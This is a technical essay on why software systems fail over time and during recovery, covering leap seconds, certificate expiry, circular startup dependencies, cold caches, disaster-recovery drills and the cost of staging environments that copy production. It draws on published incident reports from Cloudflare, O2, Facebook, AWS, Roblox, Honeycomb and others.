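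At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, a leap second broke part of Cloudflare's DNS service. The program measured how quickly other servers answered its lookups by subtracting the start time from the end time. If a lookup took 5 milliseconds and the clock went back a second in the middle, the result was 5 − 1,000 = −995 milliseconds. As Graham-Cumming explains in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, the program averaged its measurements, and a few such results could make an average negative. It then passed the average to a function that picks a random number and crashes if given a negative value.

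At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare were affected. Engineers fixed the mistake by changing one character, and the last effects ended at 06:45. Strowes's *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* also mentions a bug report from the network equipment maker Cisco, and remarks that leap seconds always expose bugs.

A program can avoid the problem by measuring durations with a monotonic clock, which only moves forward. Go, the language Cloudflare used, did not offer one until later in 2017.

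On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international authority on units, voted to stop adjusting UTC with leap seconds from 20 May 2027, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026). BIPM's *Resolution 4 of the 27th CGPM* (2022) had allowed until 2035 for this change. According to 罗's *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (2026), the permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation will grow from 0.9 seconds to an hour, which should be enough for centuries.

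One reason for the hurry was that the Earth's recent rotation meant timekeepers might have had to remove a second for the first time. All 27 leap seconds so far were additions, so no production system has run its code for a removal. The last addition caused the Cloudflare failure, and programs written since then have never run during a leap second. Abolishing leap seconds removes these risks, but a clock can still go backwards when a machine corrects it for running fast, and the same subtraction will then give a negative number.

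Many older programs store Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, as a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, it typically wraps round to a large negative number, which programs read as a date in December 1901. Storing the time as a 64-bit number solves the problem, and most current operating systems do this, but old devices, file formats and database tables may not.

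Some of these failures will come before 2038, because programs also calculate future dates. If the online shop gives a twelve-year guarantee on saucepans, every guarantee it has issued since 20 January 2026 expires after the limit.

### Certificates that run out

Unlike calendar mistakes, expiry dates are deliberate. A certificate lets one program check another's identity, and its expiry date limits how long it can be used if it is stolen or outdated. When that date passes, a connection that worked a second earlier fails, even though nobody has changed anything.

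At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services when a certificate expired in software from its supplier Ericsson. The software manages connections as phones move around the network. According to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program itself. Finding a fix that worked took about twelve hours, and O2 then restored services gradually to avoid overloading the network.

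Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the fault to two software versions used by operators in several countries. TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks* gives the reported total as 11 countries. Backup equipment running the same version would have failed at the same moment.

Ofcom, the British regulator, cleared O2. It considered O2's tests of new software robust, but they were not designed to find such a fault, and nobody had told O2 about the certificate. Ofcom also judged that further precautions would not have been technically or commercially feasible. That is fair to O2, which did not know there was a date to look for. Ericsson has less of an excuse, because its developers could have read the date in the certificate.

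Ten-year certificates make such dates even easier to forget. On 9 March 2025, Google's apps stopped connecting to Chromecast Audio devices and second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television. The apparent cause, according to Cluley (2025) in *Chromecast chaos*, was the expiry of a ten-year intermediate certificate, which other certificates depend on for their validity. Google (2025) announced that it had found the cause but did not name it. The blog mensfeld.pl describes a workaround that involved changing the date and time, which is good evidence that the failure depended on the clock.

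Google began releasing a fix on 13 March. Some owners had already tried a factory reset and could not set up their devices again until they received an update to Google's app, which reached all users on 20 March.

Certificates still expire unnoticed. On 17 October 2026 the internet company No-IP reported that its mail server's certificate had expired, in a notice reproduced by Pingoru's *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com* (2026). Email programs showed warnings or could not send and receive mail, but webmail under the same name worked normally, so someone who checked only the web page would have missed the problem. An expired certificate may also have caused a larger outage, at Microsoft 365 on 31 August that year, but the evidence is weaker. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) infers the cause from error messages, and Microsoft had confirmed only that there was an outage.

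### Testing with a shifted clock

Testers can check how a program will behave on a future date by changing the time it receives. Developers can write the program to get the time from a function that a test can replace with one that returns, for example, 29 February 2028. For a program without such a function, a tool such as libfaketime intercepts requests for the time and returns a different time. Testers can also change the whole machine's clock after turning off the service that would correct it.

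Any of these methods could have exposed Azure's mistake on a single machine. Exposing Cloudflare's fault required a test that moved the clock back a second during a lookup, because changing the date to January 2017 would not have revealed it. To find an expiry, testers have to move the clock past it. A test set one year ahead would have missed the expiry of the Chromecast certificate for most of its ten years.

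Shifting the clock is much harder when several machines work together. Suppose the online shop sets its staging web servers to 29 February 2028 and leaves everything else in December 2026:

- The certificates on its other servers have expired by the web servers' clocks, so connections fail before the test reaches the checkout page.
- The login server issues tokens, temporary proofs that a customer has logged in. A token that lasts an hour appears to be more than a year out of date.
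- The payment company's practice service still uses the real date. Many such services reject requests with a time more than a few minutes off, so that attackers cannot resend old ones.
- The database stamps orders with its own time, so a page that lists today's orders is empty.

None of these problems would occur on the real 29 February, but any of them could hide a fault that would. The shop could avoid most of them by shifting the clock on every machine in an isolated environment, issuing new certificates for it and replacing outside services with mocks. It would also have to discard the database afterwards, or orders from 2028 would remain in it. This effort is seldom worthwhile for calendar mistakes, because they are usually confined to code that can be tested in one program, as with Azure's fault, which was in a single calculation.

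### Keeping track of expiry dates

Tracking expiry dates is easier than testing with a shifted clock, because the date is usually written in the certificate. A company can keep an inventory of its certificates, licences and domain names, with an expiry date and a responsible person for each. O2 could not have listed a certificate it did not know about, so Ofcom now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage their certificates.

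An inventory can also be wrong about which certificate is in use. *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026), by 12happy, a company that sells monitoring, says that web servers generally load a certificate when they start. If renewal software saves a new file but does not make the server reload it, visitors still get the old certificate. A load balancer may also have its own copy, or one of several servers may have missed the update. The company recommends checking from outside the network which certificate each address serves. Given No-IP's outage, it seems worth checking mail connections as well as web pages.

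Staggered expiry limits how much can fail at once. If the shop's twenty servers have separate certificates that expire on different days, a broken renewal process stops one server first, and engineers have a day to fix it before the next one stops. The shop could also let staging's certificates expire two weeks before production's. Staging would then fail first, and engineers wouldn't have to change its clock to find the problem. But staggering does not help if all the certificates depend on one intermediate certificate, as the Chromecast devices' apparently did.

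Short certificate lifetimes force companies to practise renewal. If a certificate lasts ten years, the person who installed it has probably left by the time it expires, and nobody may have tried the renewal procedure in the meantime. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime of public website certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Companies will have to automate renewal to keep up with that schedule.

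Automation also helps when a certificate stops being valid before its expiry date. In October 2026 the issuer GoDaddy revoked more than 400,000 certificates over a compliance problem, according to a notice from one affected customer in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). A company could not have foreseen this from an inventory of expiry dates, but with a working automatic process it can replace a certificate quickly on any day.

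One objection to renewing certificates more often is that each renewal can fail. If a company has 100 certificates and 0.5% of renewals fail, renewing once a year produces an average of one failure every two years, while renewing every month produces six a year. Issuers and networks also have faults. Pingoru's *Service outage* (2026) records a major certificate issuance outage at ZeroSSL on 15 November 2026. Four days earlier, Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026) advised customers to pause certificate redeployments while the company investigated a fault.

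A failed renewal does not stop a service until the old certificate expires, and Cloudflare noted that certificates already in production were working normally. If a company renews a 47-day certificate after 30 days, it has 17 days to notice and repair a failure. Frequent renewal is safer as long as someone receives an alert and the time left before expiry is longer than a repair could take. With a certificate that lasts only a few days, a weekend outage at the issuer could use up all of that time.

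The objection is stronger for household devices. Many manufacturers still issue each device a single long-lived certificate, according to *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration* (McAllister, 2025), written for DigiCert, which sells certificates. A device left in a drawer for six months cannot renew a 47-day certificate, so when its owner plugs it in again, it has to request a new one using an expired identity. Manufacturers could instead issue certificates that last for years and have connected devices renew them annually, so that a broken renewal process would be noticed long before most devices stopped working.

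## Why do systems fail to start again after an outage?

The device in the drawer can't get a new certificate without a valid one. Large systems can have a similar circular dependency, because their programs rely on one another to start, find addresses and check identities. A system that has run for years may therefore be unable to restart once all of it has stopped.

This problem seldom appears in staging. When the online shop updates its login server there, the database, the network and the tool that installs programs keep running, and nobody is waiting to log in. A power cut in production stops everything at once, while customers keep trying to log in. A program that restarts successfully in staging every day may therefore never have been started under those conditions.

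### When the repair needs the broken system

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone (Facebook, 2021). A bug prevented the tool that checks such commands from stopping this one.

Facebook's DNS servers, at smaller sites around the world, were still working. Engineers had programmed them to stop announcing their addresses to the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, which normally means the site has a bad connection. The rule makes sense when one site has a fault, because the others keep answering. This time every site lost contact, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their addresses and nobody could find Facebook's servers. A test that cut off a single site would probably have passed.

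The engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal and the backup connections were down. Many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS, so those had failed too. The company sent people to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to be hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even in person.

A system can fail to start again because of a circular dependency, in which two parts each need the other to be running before they can start or be repaired. OpenAI's engineers encountered one in 2024, when they needed the overloaded control plane to remove the program that was overloading it. GitHub, which stores its own code as well as other companies' code, describes a less obvious kind. A script that updates a database calls an internal service, which tries to download the latest version of a tool from GitHub. If GitHub is down,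 the script that might repair it fails.

GitHub's teams used to look for such loops by reading their scripts, but often found them only during an incident. Blocking access to github.com would be a simple test, but the machines that run the scripts also serve customers and need that access. Blocking access only for the scripts would avoid this problem.

### Finding an order in which services can start

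Suppose the shop's engineers list what each service needs in order to start. The package store holds finished programs, and the deployment tool installs them on servers.

| Service | Needs |
|---|---|
| Network | Nothing |
| Database | Network |
| Login server | Network, database |
| Package store | Network, deployment tool |
| Deployment tool | Login server, package store |
| Checkout | Database, login server, deployment tool |

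This is a dependency graph, which engineers usually draw with an arrow from each service to everything it needs. To find a starting order, they repeatedly cross off any service whose needs are all running. The network goes first, then the database, then the login server. After that they are stuck, because each of the three remaining services needs another of the three. Checkout needs the deployment tool, and the deployment tool and the package store form a cycle because each needs the other.

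The cycle does no harm on an ordinary day, because if the package store crashes, the deployment tool reinstalls it. But if both are down, neither can start. If the shop installs the package store some other way, it can start its systems in this order: network, database, login server, package store, deployment tool, checkout.

Atlassian had almost exactly this cycle in 2021. Its deployment system, Micros, installed Artifactory, the company's package store, but also needed Artifactory to run. Atlassian spent six months moving Artifactory to Kubernetes. It also adopted a rule that assigns every service to a numbered layer and lets it depend only on services in lower layers. This rule prevents cycles, so any system that follows it can start from the lowest layer up.

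The rule covers only hard dependencies, which a service cannot run without. It excludes soft dependencies such as logging and monitoring. Atlassian still had many hard dependencies to fix. For example, the networking team's code belonged to layer 4 but was stored in systems in layers 17 and 36, so the team could not have rebuilt the network without first starting much of what ran on it. Atlassian now copies such code to a low layer and uses the copy for everyday releases, so that engineers will notice if the copy stops working.

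A dependency graph is only as accurate as the list of dependencies used to build it. Atlassian compiled its list by surveying hundreds of service owners, and later added records of network traffic. Those records can reveal connections that people forgot, but if one program contacts another only while starting, that connection may not appear in them for months.

A dependency cycle can occur in a system of any size, so the shop could find this one by turning off all of staging and starting it again. But staging would need its own login server, package store and deployment tool. If it used production's, which are already running, the restart would succeed despite the cycle. Atlassian got a fairer test when it built a separate environment for government customers from scratch.

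Before release, Meta automatically tests for dependency cycles. It built a framework called BellJar for this because it did not trust theory or design documents to establish whether a system could recover (Meta, 2022). Meta credits these tests with catching most, if not all, cycles and keeps a recovery kit for any they miss (Meta, 2026).

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular dependency that reached production at Meta. The paper does not date the incident, which may be older than some of the tests for such dependencies. Meta's schedulers start and stop programs, and keep their records in separate data stores. One scheduler had come to manage the data store it depended on. A faulty release made it stop programs that should have kept running, including that store. The scheduler then failed, and engineers could not roll back the release because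 a normal rollback needs a working scheduler. They used the BellJar tools to start a copy of the scheduler without relying on a running one. The release had reached only one data centre, and the engineers had already redirected that centre's users elsewhere.

### Empty caches

Even when its parts start in the correct order, a system may fail in its first minutes because its cache is empty, a problem engineers call a cold start. Suppose the shop's customers normally cause 10,000 lookups a second, and a cache answers 95% of them. The database handles the other 500 and can handle up to 2,000. After a power cut the cache is empty, so all 10,000 lookups go to the database, five times what it can handle. The database may then answer so slowly that the cache never fills.

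If the shop admits a tenth of its customers, the database gets 1,000 lookups a second, which it can handle. Once the cache can answer 80% of lookups, the database gets only 200 a second. Admitting everyone at that point would raise this to 2,000, exactly the database's limit, so the shop should admit customers in smaller steps. It should also expect more database lookups than calculated here, because each new customer asks for their own past orders, which the cache does not yet contain.

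The games platform Roblox, which has 50 million daily players, had to refill its caches in October 2021 at the end of a 73-hour outage. Its programs found one another through a directory service called Consul. Roblox (2022) traces the outage to two faults in Consul, one of them in a feature that Roblox had been turning on for more services over several months. On 27 October, Roblox extended the feature to the service that routes traffic and gave that service 50% more machines. Consul ran well for a day and then became very slow.

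Roblox's monitoring also depended on Consul, so the engineers lost the measurements they most needed. They suspected bad hardware, then too much traffic, and moved Consul to servers with twice as many cores. As with Microsoft's gateway, the extra cores probably made matters worse. The engineers took about two days to identify the feature and turn it off. Monitoring is a soft dependency by Atlassian's definitions, and Atlassian treats removing cycles of soft dependencies as a bonus. Roblox's experience suggests giving monitoring a higher priority, because engineers need it to find the fault they have to repair.

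Roblox's Consul system was stable by 8 p.m. on 30 October, but it took nearly 21 more hours to let all players back in. Restoring the caches took nine of those hours. Roblox had built its cache installation tool for small adjustments to caches already in use, and the tool did not work well for starting a large cluster from nothing. Some of the scheduling data was also wrong, probably because the engineers had reset Consul to an earlier state during the outage. The engineers then let in randomly chosen players in steps of about 10%, checking the databases and caches at each step.

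Estimates of restart time also become outdated as a system grows. After its storage service S3 failed in February 2017, AWS said it had not completely restarted two central parts of S3 in its larger regions for many years. Both had grown enormously since their last full restart, and restarting them took longer than expected.

The system that prepares new machines may also be unable to handle many at once. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an automation fault that wiped the machines at small sites around the world. The installation system could not set up thousands of machines at once, partly because a recent fault limited each of its workers to two tasks, a limit nobody would have noticed while replacing a few machines a day. Most of the capacity took three days to return.

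### Everyone returns at once

Waiting customers can also overload a system even when its caches are full. Suppose 200,000 phones run the shop's app, and they all log in again within 20 seconds of the shop coming back online. The shop then gets 10,000 logins a second, when 50 might be normal. If each phone waits for a random time of up to an hour, about 56 log in each second. Microsoft's gateway servers failed again under returning traffic, and when Google's Service Control restarted in June 2025, it overloaded a database.

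A company's own machines can cause such a surge. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one in October 2025 that lasted far longer than the fault that led to it. DynamoDB is a database that many Amazon services use. One program plans which network addresses DNS should list for it, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. Late on 19 October they acted in an unlucky order:

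1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then ran into long delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The first copy, relying on its old check, overwrote the newer plan with its own.
4. The second copy cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

DynamoDB's main address in the region was now empty, and the automation could not fix it. Engineers repaired it by hand, and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., after less than three hours. But EC2, which rents out virtual machines, did not work normally until 1:50 p.m.

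EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical server, which it renews by checking in with the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage, and Amazon could not start new virtual machines on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to replace the leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued them again.

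As an invented example, suppose the lease system can handle 100 leases a second, each attempt expires after 60 seconds, and 30,000 servers are waiting. The system handles 6,000 in the first minute. The other 24,000 attempts expire, and those servers try again, joining the queue behind their own expired attempts. From then on, almost every attempt the system reaches has already expired, which makes this another metastable failure. If engineers empty the queue and admit 5,000 servers at a time, each group takes 50 seconds and all 30,000 servers take five minutes.

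Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited new work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. The next system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, then had its own backlog and did not catch up until 10:36. Meanwhile some new machines had no working network, so health checks on them failed and load balancers took healthy capacity out of service. Amazon already tested this management system at large scale. Tests of a healthy system do not cover recovery, however large they are, and Amazon is now adding recovery tests.

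### The shutdown that Cloudflare had not tried

Cloudflare ran most of its control plane in three data centres in Oregon, so that any two could carry on without the third. On 2 November 2023, the largest one lost power. According to *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), the company had tested turning off each of the other two data centres, and both together. In the largest, it had turned off only the machines that belonged to the shared system, never the whole building.

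Two log-processing services ran only in that building, outside the shared system, and some programs in the shared system could not work without them. Earlier tests covered most of the possible shutdowns but always left these two services running, and only a test that shut them down could have revealed the dependency.

Cloudflare moved the affected services to a backup site in Europe. Customers' programs had been retrying for two hours, and their requests immediately overloaded the services there. The engineers limited the number of requests, and most of the control plane was working again about six hours after the power failed. Restarting the servers in the building that had lost power took until 4 November. Rebuilding the servers that configure the others took three hours, and rebuilding each of the others took between ten minutes and two hours.

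The company then moved services and databases out of the building, added capacity, and in February 2024 cut off the data centre as a test. The test exposed a flaw in the delivery of logs to customers, but customers noticed nothing because a site in Amsterdam took over. On 26 March the building lost power again. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024) report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that the control plane recovered by itself in seven minutes and that log delivery also worked.

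Most of that improvement presumably came from five months of rebuilding, and the test checked that work. Prince and colleagues also report that the cold start took about 10 hours instead of 72, but this comparison is less reliable. According to the first report, everything was back within 41 hours, and some of that time was spent replacing broken circuit breakers.

### Breaking production on purpose

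For many years, Google has held annual recovery exercises in which hundreds of staff spend several days responding to an invented disaster while colleagues turn off real systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes one that simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters. Teams in other offices were supposed to take over, but the system for redirecting alerts to them was in the disaster area. Some engineers had planned to run services from their desktop computers but could not log in to them.

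Many of the faults were outside the software. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than a hundred people found the plan, but the conference line could take only 40.

Dropbox, which stores customers' files, worked up more gradually to unplugging its main site in San Jose. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) describes a first test in which the team unplugged one of two buildings in the Dallas area. The number of successful requests fell at once because programs in the other building depended on servers in the unplugged one, and the team reconnected the cables after about four minutes. A few weeks later, the team unplugged both buildings for half an hour, after first moving critical services away, and saw no effect on customers. It then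 unplugged San Jose for half an hour on 18 November 2021, also without visible harm.

Dropbox redirected traffic before these tests, so they did not simulate a sudden disaster. Its database copies in other regions always lag slightly behind, and its recovery plan assumed some warning before the main site failed. Meta goes further by cutting power to whole regions without preparing them first. It began with new regions that had no users, then moved to copies of production regions, its smallest live regions, and finally large ones. So far it has mostly tested storage and databases this way, and is only now turning to regions with live user traffic.

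Meta's preparations uncovered a fault that would have been hard to find in a smaller test. When a region loses power, programs receive a warning signal to shut down. The signal also shut down the programs that manage the shutdown, so some other programs never received it. Meta's engineers fixed this by letting the managing programs ignore the signal.

But drills only cover failures that someone thought of. In 2021, Facebook's engineers had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged electrical systems. Earlier drills helped them do this, but none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

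### When the exercise causes the outage

On 5 December 2025 Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, simulated the loss of one of the three zones in its European region. The system survived, but according to Hebert's *Incident Report*, engineers following their written instructions during the cleanup destroyed servers that held the only complete copies of some incoming data.

Honeycomb had rehearsed the exercise four times on smaller clusters. In the smallest possible cluster, each of the three zones has one server, and every server has a copy of each set of data. The exercise removes one server and the cleanup removes another, so at least one complete copy survives no matter when the cleanup happens. A larger cluster might have two servers per zone, with each set of data on one server in each zone. The exercise removes a whole zone, and two new servers start copying data. If the cleanup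 then removes one old server from each remaining zone before the copying has finished, a quarter of the data sets lose both of their complete copies.

In production, about a third of the data sets in Honeycomb's main store suffered some damage. The service could not accept customers' data for several hours, and the last repairs took until 17 December. Hebert thinks rehearsals on a cluster more like production would have been much more likely, though not certain, to expose the mistake. Rehearsal did help with the repair, because the engineers practised the whole move to a new cluster in a test environment first, and the real move took two hours without serious trouble.

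Other exercises have gone wrong. Google once blocked access to one test database out of a hundred, and users lost access to important systems within minutes. Engineers tried to undo the change but couldn't, because nobody had tested the rollback. They found another way to restore access within an hour, and Google now tests rollbacks before large exercises. In May 2020, a Dropbox script for moving work between sites stopped halfway and caused a 47-minute outage.

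Even successful exercises can cause downtime. Dropbox's monthly exercises caused eight or nine minutes each in early 2021, and four or five by the end of the year. The online shop might accept ten minutes of downtime a year, plus a one-in-fifty chance that the exercise causes an eight-hour outage. That averages about 20 minutes a year. If practice would cut the recovery from a real disaster from 24 hours to two, the exercise reduces average downtime overall as long as the chance of a disaster is above about 1.5% a year. The shop would have trouble estimating the 24 hours because it has never tried such a recovery.

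Honeycomb's fault would still have been there if the company had skipped the exercise. A real failure would have required the same cleanup, which would probably have destroyed the same kind of servers, and it would have come at an unplanned time. Honeycomb could have picked a better time for the exercise, which fell on a Friday and took up the engineers' weekend.

This argument is weaker when an exercise might permanently destroy data, because an average in minutes does not reflect that loss. Meta tolerates brief errors but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting effects outside one region. A small company with one data centre may not be able to cut the power and stay within those limits. It can still restore its backups onto separate machines, start everything there from scratch, and time the process.

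## How closely can staging copy production, and at what cost?

Honeycomb's rehearsal clusters were too small to expose the mistake in its cleanup. The obvious remedy is a better copy of production, but engineers disagree about how much money and effort to spend on one.

### The argument over parity

*Dev/prod parity*, one of the Twelve-Factor App's twelve rules for building web applications, recommends keeping development, staging and production as similar as possible. The rule is meant to close three gaps: the long delay between writing code and releasing it, the division between the people who write it and those who release it, and the use of different tools in different environments.

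The strictest advice in The Twelve-Factor App is to use the same type and version of database, queue and cache in every environment. A developer may prefer SQLite, a lightweight database, on a laptop when production uses PostgreSQL. Tiny incompatibilities between the two make code fail in production after passing its tests. Each failure discourages the team from releasing often, which The Twelve-Factor App considers extremely harmful over an application's lifetime. Installing PostgreSQL on the laptop takes little effort by comparison.

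Charity Majors of Honeycomb would spend much less time on staging and much more on guard rails for production, because most interesting problems appear only with real users, data and load. Majors also thinks copies of production teach bad habits, such as taking shortcuts and running commands that would be dangerous in production. *Testing in production*, by Majors, says many systems are too big and expensive to clone, and that a clone of Facebook would also need clients that match Facebook's in number and behavior.

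The engineer Cindy Sridharan takes a milder position. In a passage that Karow quotes, she thinks many organisations rely on staging too much, often as their only test before a full release, though she denies that it is useless. *Testing in Production, the safe way* (2018), a summary of her argument, lists some easily overlooked differences between staging and production. For example, if staging runs the database and the application on one machine, no test will encounter a network fault between them. But in a passage that Soric quotes, Sridharan also warns that safe testing in production takes a lot of automation and systems designed for it. A small company without automatic rollbacks can't save money just by closing its staging environment.

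Outages are evidence against the strong form of either view. Flagsmith, which sells feature flags, had a 44-minute outage in 2021 after testing the code in a staging environment with the same technology as production. The data was different, according to Flagsmith's *Why You Should Be Testing in Production and The Best Practices*. However, Majors's own company might have avoided its December 2025 outage with a more realistic rehearsal cluster.

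The two sides disagree about whether a company can afford to remove the differences that cause outages. The answer depends on the difference. Microsoft needed one test server with enough processor cores, the Exchange configuration and realistic traffic. TSB needed to close its cash machines for three or four hours. Reddit needed a few route reflectors in a test cluster, which would have been cheap to add, but nobody remembered that production used them. In these cases, knowing what to copy was harder than paying for it. That is not true of copying a system at full size.

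### What a copy costs

Suppose the online shop has grown to 500 servers. Shi, Gan and Wang (2018) put the price of renting 100 machines for an hour at about $100, so assume each server costs $1 an hour. Assume too that an engineer costs $200,000 a year and the shop makes 40 risky changes a year. The shop could keep a full copy of production all year, keep a copy one-tenth the size, or rent a full copy for six hours before each risky change.

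| Copy | Server-hours a year | Servers | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, full size | 4,380,000 | $4.38 million | $0.8 million (4 engineers) | $5.18 million |
| Permanent, one-tenth | 438,000 | $0.44 million | $0.4 million (2 engineers) | $0.84 million |
| Full size, six hours before each risky change | 120,000 | $0.12 million | $0.6 million (3 engineers) | $0.72 million |

Engineers have to keep the staging copy's settings, versions, certificates and test data up to date. A copy one-tenth the size of production has fewer servers but just as many different programs, so it needs more than a tenth of the labour of a full-size copy. A temporary copy needs software that can build the whole system on demand, and engineers have to repair that software whenever production changes. Kimmina (2026), in *Recent Readings*, describes this work at a company with hundreds of services,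 where every new environment needs hundreds of queues, database tables and other parts.

These labour figures assume that software manages most of the servers. *DieCast*, by Gupta, Vishwanath and Vahdat, describes people as the largest cost of running a test system and expects the number of administrators to grow with the number of machines. If staffing grew that way here, the permanent full copy would need 20 engineers instead of four and would cost about $8.4 million a year.

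By the table's figures, the permanent full copy costs $4.34 million a year more than the one-tenth copy. If downtime costs the shop $100,000 an hour, the full copy has to prevent about 43 more hours of it each year to break even, which makes it a bad investment for the shop. A company that loses $10 million an hour would break even by preventing 26 more minutes of downtime a year.

The temporary copy is the cheapest, but it only helps with changes that someone recognises as risky. Amazon's engineers, for example, brought down Kinesis with a routine addition of servers. The copy also starts with new machines, so it would have missed Datadog's fault, which affected only machines that had been running for a while. It also needs data, and copying 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, so the shop would have to copy many parts in parallel or start from stored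 snapshots.

The shop could combine the two cheaper options by keeping a one-tenth copy for everyday changes and renting a full copy for risky ones. If the same three engineers looked after both, this would cost about $1.2 million a year. The shop could also add one server of the largest kind it uses in production. Even at $4 an hour, that server would cost only $35,000 a year, and it could expose a fault like the one in Microsoft's gateway.

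### Imitating a large system on a small one

Researchers have also found ways to imitate large systems without renting all the machines. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) studied 55 faults reported from clusters of 100 to 1,900 machines. In 52 of the faults, the program looped through a list that grew with the system, such as a list of all the nodes.

One of these faults was in the Cassandra database. Every second, each node sent other nodes its information about the cluster, and they compared it with their own. When a new cluster started, each node's work grew with the cube of the number of nodes, so a node in a cluster of 512 had 4,096 times as much work as a node in a cluster of 32. Nodes fell behind with their messages, and other nodes wrongly declared them dead.

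ScaleCheck looks for such loops by starting a small cluster on one computer, adding nodes up to about 30, and recording which lists get longer. It then searches the code for loops that use those lists. It found 131 in Cassandra. Many are harmless, so engineers have to write tests that run the suspicious ones in a large cluster, which ScaleCheck imitates on the same computer.

Fitting a large cluster onto one computer is difficult because the nodes compete for its processor. When the researchers started many copies of Cassandra, the timing became unrealistic at about 50 nodes. Running all the nodes inside a single program, with shared queues, raised the limit to about 130. To go further, the researchers ran the heaviest calculations once and recorded each calculation's result and duration. In later runs, a node waits for the recorded time and then uses the recorded result. Waiting takes almost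 no processor time, so a 16-core computer could imitate 512 nodes.

The recordings make the imitation more accurate. In a test of the Cassandra fault with 256 nodes, the imitation without recordings wrongly declared nodes dead about 21,000 times, compared with about 2,000 times in a real cluster. With the recordings, its count was close to the real cluster's. Stuardo and colleagues reproduced ten known faults in four storage systems and found four new ones. HDFS developers had been looking for one of the new faults for four weeks after it affected a customer.

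The method needs few machines but a lot of labour. The researchers had to change between 179 and 918 lines of code in each system and write the tests by hand, and they had tested only 57 of Cassandra's 131 loops. ScaleCheck imitates only the number of nodes, not heavy traffic or large amounts of data. OpenAI's telemetry fault was of the kind ScaleCheck is designed to find. Faults that appear only at larger scales are not isolated cases; a later study, *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems* (2022), collected more than 350 of them from ten systems.

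DieCast instead uses fewer machines and runs the test more slowly. Gupta and colleagues put ten virtual machines on each physical one, gave each a tenth of the processor, and slowed their clocks to a tenth of normal speed. A calculation that takes 100 seconds on a real server then takes 1,000 seconds, but the virtual machine's clock advances by only 100. The same method works for the network, because data arriving at 100 megabits a second appears to the virtual machine to arrive at a gigabit a second. The shop could use its 50 staging servers to imitate all 500 in production, but a six-hour test would take two and a half days.

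Gupta and colleagues tried this on a commercial file system from Panasas, whose customers had much larger computers than the company could afford for testing. The speeds they measured were within 5% of those on real hardware. They then used 100 physical machines to imitate 1,000 clients, a larger test than Panasas had ever been able to run.

But slowing the clock doesn't create more memory or disk space, so ten virtual machines still have to share what one physical machine has. It also alters the exact timing of events, which can hide faults that depend on two things happening at nearly the same moment. A memory leak that takes a week to do harm would take ten weeks to appear. Stuardo and colleagues object that packing 500 nodes onto one machine would make a one-hour test last 500 hours, or about three weeks.

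### Copying a network without its cables

Networks are easier to imitate because the software that determines where routers send traffic can also run on ordinary servers. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes how Microsoft does this. The system runs the router manufacturers' own software in virtual machines and containers (lightweight isolated environments), using the settings from production. Engineers can then try a change there before making it on the real network.

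Microsoft needed to migrate more than 30 regions to a new arrangement while customers kept using them. In a 2019 talk at NANOG, a forum for network operators, the company described using an emulated replica of about 5,000 routers to prepare. Engineers could go through the whole procedure step by step, reset the replica, try another approach and train colleagues. Previously, they had tested the steps on a few laboratory devices and rolled back if the real change failed.

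Other companies have since built their own. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a platform called Crescent, which Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues designed to emulate only part of a data centre's network. This saves money because such networks repeat the same pattern, but the team learned from past incidents how hard it is to decide which part is safe to leave out.

More recently, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, built a version from open-source tools, described in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (2025). They imitated up to 1,000 devices on a cluster of 17 machines. They also copied a 30-router part of Google's network, with complex production settings and millions of recorded routes. This copy took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle. A separate program then checked where packets would go, which can reveal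 lost connections that a few test messages would miss.

Running the manufacturers' software avoids relying on hand-written models of routers, which can lack features that production networks use. Batfish, a widely used program based on such models, could not read any of the 1,500 Google production configurations the team gave it because they used features it did not support. Running the real software can also reveal conflicts between different manufacturers' software. In one outage at Google, a router from one company sent an unusual but valid message that crashed another company's routing software.

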